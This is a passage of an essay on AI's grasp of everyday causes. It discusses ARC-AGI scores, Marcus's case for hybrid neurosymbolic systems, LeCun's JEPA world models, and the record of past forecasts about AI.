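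But the proof is weak evidence of how well models understand everyday causes. Everything a mathematician needs for a proof follows from the axioms, whereas reasoning alone can't establish whether the floor in front of a waiter is wet. A model can also fail at a proof thousands of times and lose only computing time, but it can't fail that often when serving food to customers. Everyday causes also include people's motives, which they may hide.

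Mathematical ability helps once someone has turned an everyday problem into a formal one. In the Flip Test, the agent that measured pictures had no trouble with the physics of a box on a table, and its few errors came mainly from perception. For problems like this, better reasoning will bring only small gains until perception improves.

### ARC-AGI and games without instructions

GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, when it received a verified score of 7.78% in July on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve without training. The contrast seemed to illustrate the sceptics' view.

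François Chollet started the ARC-AGI series in 2019 to test whether a system can learn something new from a few examples. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows pairs of colored grids, and the system has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5% of the first version's puzzles in 2024, and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% that December using an enormous amount of computing power. By early 2026, Adaline's *ARC-AGI In 2026* described the first version as looking "solved" at the top end.

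The second version has harder puzzles. Its main competition requires systems to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a benchmark made of games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed the first time they played, so 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as they did. At launch, ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the series, reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI.

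| Version | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, grid puzzles | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder grid puzzles | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 91.25% (competition winner, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.26% (frontier AI at launch, March 2026) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, model keeps its reasoning | – | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

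GPT-6.2 Astra scores only 70.3% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward just the notes it writes. Gemini 4 Argon's score falls even further, from 97.5% in the other set-up to 49.8%. The standard set-up is useful for comparing companies on equal terms, but the other seems a better guide to what the models can do, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how an earlier model in the same family played. The model wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules, invented a shorthand for tracking the board, and used both to plan. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Thinking longer also made it cheaper to run in the standard set-up. It scored 62.7% for about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting, but 38.6% for $48,000 at the medium setting because it wasted more moves.

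This is very good evidence that a language model can build a world model of something unfamiliar, including the effects of each intervention. But the games are much tidier than a kitchen. Each cell has one color, nothing slips or spills, and the game waits while the player thinks. And although keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorizing them, it doesn't prevent the model from being trained on similar ones.

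### Whether coding agents are the hybrid Marcus wanted

Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols as ordinary software does. This combination is called neurosymbolic AI. Marcus says people misremember his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* as setting an upper limit on AI. By his account, it argued only that making language models bigger would not be enough without symbolic tools.

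Marcus now thinks the field has taken his advice. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he praises Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because its core is a large set of if-then rules with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. He also counts any model that runs code as a hybrid, since the code does an important part of the work.

The ARC-AGI results support him on the value of such combinations. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built software called Schema that makes a model write a game's rules as a program. Schema compares the program's predictions with what has happened in the game, has the model correct the program, and then uses it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it. The second figure is slightly inflated because they reran any game that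 scored below 80 with more reasoning and counted the better result, but this can't explain most of the 82-point difference.

Symbolic AI does much worse without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a purely symbolic system that scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combining it with the neural system that won in 2025 raised the score to 31.53%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a tighter combination, in which a language model writes and tests the programs itself. That system scored 87.22 on the same benchmark's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

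A language model that writes and runs code is a hybrid in Marcus's sense, but it doesn't have everything he asked for. *The Next Decade in AI* also called for systems that reason over a detailed model of the world. Schema builds such a model for one game, and a coding agent builds something like it for one piece of software. Neither has an explicit model of how kitchens or customers work.

Marcus also gives the neural network too little credit. Programming languages have existed for decades, but until language models, no machine could write the right program for a new problem. The choice of model also matters a great deal. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up, where every model runs with the same surrounding software, Claude Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Argon by 31 points.

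If the large improvement that AI needed was a hybrid design, developers are already selling AI built that way. Marcus can still reply that it isn't enough. In his post on the Riemann hypothesis, he maintains that current AI isn't trustworthy enough for many applications, but this shifts his objection from the basic design to reliability.

### LeCun's alternative

More radically, LeCun proposes building the core of an intelligent system from something other than a language model. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company is building world models for industry.

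In one argument, LeCun compares the data a child takes in through the eyes with all the text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, that comes to about 115 trillion bytes. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, and children who are born blind also learn how objects behave. Developers also train models on video.

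His other argument is about continuous, noisy data. A language model can give every word in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model trained to predict a single frame, and penalized for every wrong pixel, does best by averaging the possible frames. If a ball might roll left or right, the average shows two faint balls. Much of the detail, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree behind the ball, is also not worth predicting. In a September 2026 talk, covered in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he dismissed predicting pixels as a false problem.

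LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. As Yuan and colleagues explain, training the video version works like this:

1. The software hides parts of a video.
2. An encoder turns the visible parts into a list of numbers, a kind of compressed description.
3. A predictor uses this description to guess the description of the hidden parts.
4. A second encoder, whose settings are a slowly updated average of the first one's, computes the real description from the full video.
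5. The training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to shrink the difference between the guess and the real description.

Because the system never has to reconstruct the hidden parts, its description can leave out the leaves and keep the ball. But training can fail if the encoder gives every video the same description, since every guess would then be perfect and the system would learn nothing. The slowly changing second encoder helps prevent this, and newer versions add a rule that forces the descriptions to spread out.

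Some results are promising. When Yuan and colleagues used V-JEPA 2 to pick the best of Sora 2's videos, the score on Physics-IQ rose by 4.1 points, compared with 0.2 points when they used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a JEPA to predict and to choose actions at the same time. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, up from 10.9%.

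More than half of the long tasks still failed, and planning seems to be a general weakness of the design so far. In *LeMario*, Bai (2026) trained a small JEPA from scratch on the video game *Super Mario Bros.* It predicted the next five steps well and could move Mario to nearby spots, but it couldn't reliably get him over the first major obstacle. This was one person's project, so it is weak evidence of what AMI could do with a billion dollars. It does show that a system can predict a world well and still be poor at planning how to move through it.

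Other methods have also made part of LeCun's argument outdated. Modern video generators avoid the blurred average by picking one possible outcome and drawing it sharply. The Flip Test found that they often pick the wrong one, which supports his deeper complaint that learning to draw convincing pixels doesn't teach a system what will happen. However, a language model with measuring tools judged the same pictures very well, though slowly. LeCun's approach therefore has its best chance in robotics, where a machine has to react in a fraction of a second.

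### How earlier predictions turned out

Sceptics have repeatedly named tasks that models then learned to do. In January 2022, LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Language models were answering such questions correctly by 2023. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covered an analysis of 160 ARC-AGI-3 games that attributed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7's scores of below 1% to three kinds of error. GPT-6 Astra's results came out in early September, less than six months after the benchmark.

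Some sceptics are reconsidering their views. In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

Marcus's record is more mixed. In May 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk that in 2029 AI would still be unable to follow a film, understand a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, or turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. With three years left, he looks close to losing on the last of these, since Claude and Alpöge translated into Lean a proof that would fill 250,000 pages. Agents can now write very large programs, though not reliably without bugs. His prediction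 about cooking still looks safe. He also says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and that prediction was right.

Optimists have made famous mistakes too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists. In April 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's first paid rides started in June 2025, in one city, with an employee in each car.

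Forecasts of what models can do have more often been too low than too high, even when they came from people who take AI very seriously. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's set at least once, four of them reliably, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about a working week, so her first forecast was too low and her second may have been too high, although METR now uses more open-ended tasks than she had in mind.

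Progress in mathematics surprised forecasters even more. In July, the forecast on the site Metaculus was for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it was for about 2035. Claude's estimate of the chance of a proof within a particular 40-day window was 0.05%.

These well-known cases are not a fair sample of all predictions, but they suggest that models tend to pass tests sooner than people predict, and that passing them tends to change jobs later than people predict. Test scores don't account for the danger of mistakes in radiology and taxi driving, or for the laws that govern both jobs.

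### Reasons to expect more from present methods

Many people expect current methods to be enough simply because gaps keep closing. This is reasonable, but trends can stop, and the case is stronger with a mechanism to explain why this one would continue. Cotra offers one. A one-hour programming task is hard to divide among workers because each step depends on everything before it, but a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks. Once agents can dependably do 80 hours of work, some of them could manage large projects by dividing them into pieces and assigning these to others, so a project's length would no longer be much of a barrier.

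Cotra doubts that splitting up long projects will fully work, because splitting a six-month project well enough might itself take two months of skilled work. Someone also has to notice when the pieces don't fit together. In software, this becomes clear fairly quickly, but in an advertising campaign or a reorganization it may not.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will cause human extinction, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Marcus, who thinks such fears and hopes are both exaggerated, sees nearly the same limit. They disagree mainly about how much can be definitely tested. Yudkowsky includes improving AI itself, which would make every other gap easier to close. Marcus stresses biology, business and robotics, where tests are slow or vague.

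### Different trends for people and for objects

Training models on tasks with checkable answers has also improved their performance on some tasks that developers can't easily check. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than older ones on altered stories about what people believe, though companies presumably didn't train them mainly on such stories. Working through a problem step by step is useful in almost any subject. By contrast, larger and newer video generators were barely better than others at predicting whether a box would fall.

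The difference most likely comes from how the systems are trained. Reasoning models are rewarded for reaching the right answer, while video generators mostly learn to make footage that resembles their training data. A clip of a falling box resembles that data just as well even if the box should have stayed where it was. If so, larger generators will mostly make better-looking footage without correcting these errors.

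Developers could try changing the reward. A physics simulator can compute whether a box falls, so it could score generated videos automatically, much as tests score code. That might close the gap for boxes, balls and dominoes without a new kind of system. It would be harder for the dough, wet cloth and tangled cables that a household robot has to handle, because these are difficult to simulate accurately. LeCun's choice to pursue a different design looks more sensible for such things than for office work.

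Learning to understand people is harder still, because no simulator can check a model's explanation of why an employee resigned. Simulators also can't check professional judgments, such as which research question is worth a year's work, and more reasoning doesn't make up for this missing feedback. METR's tests in November found models weak at this kind of judgment.

The best feedback on AI systems' work probably comes from real use. When an accountant corrects an AI-written tax plan, or a client rejects a design, the developer could learn something that no benchmark contains. This feedback is slow and noisy, but millions of people now produce it every day. Companies can collect it only from systems already in use, so AI may have to spread before developers can make some of the improvements that sceptics want to see first.
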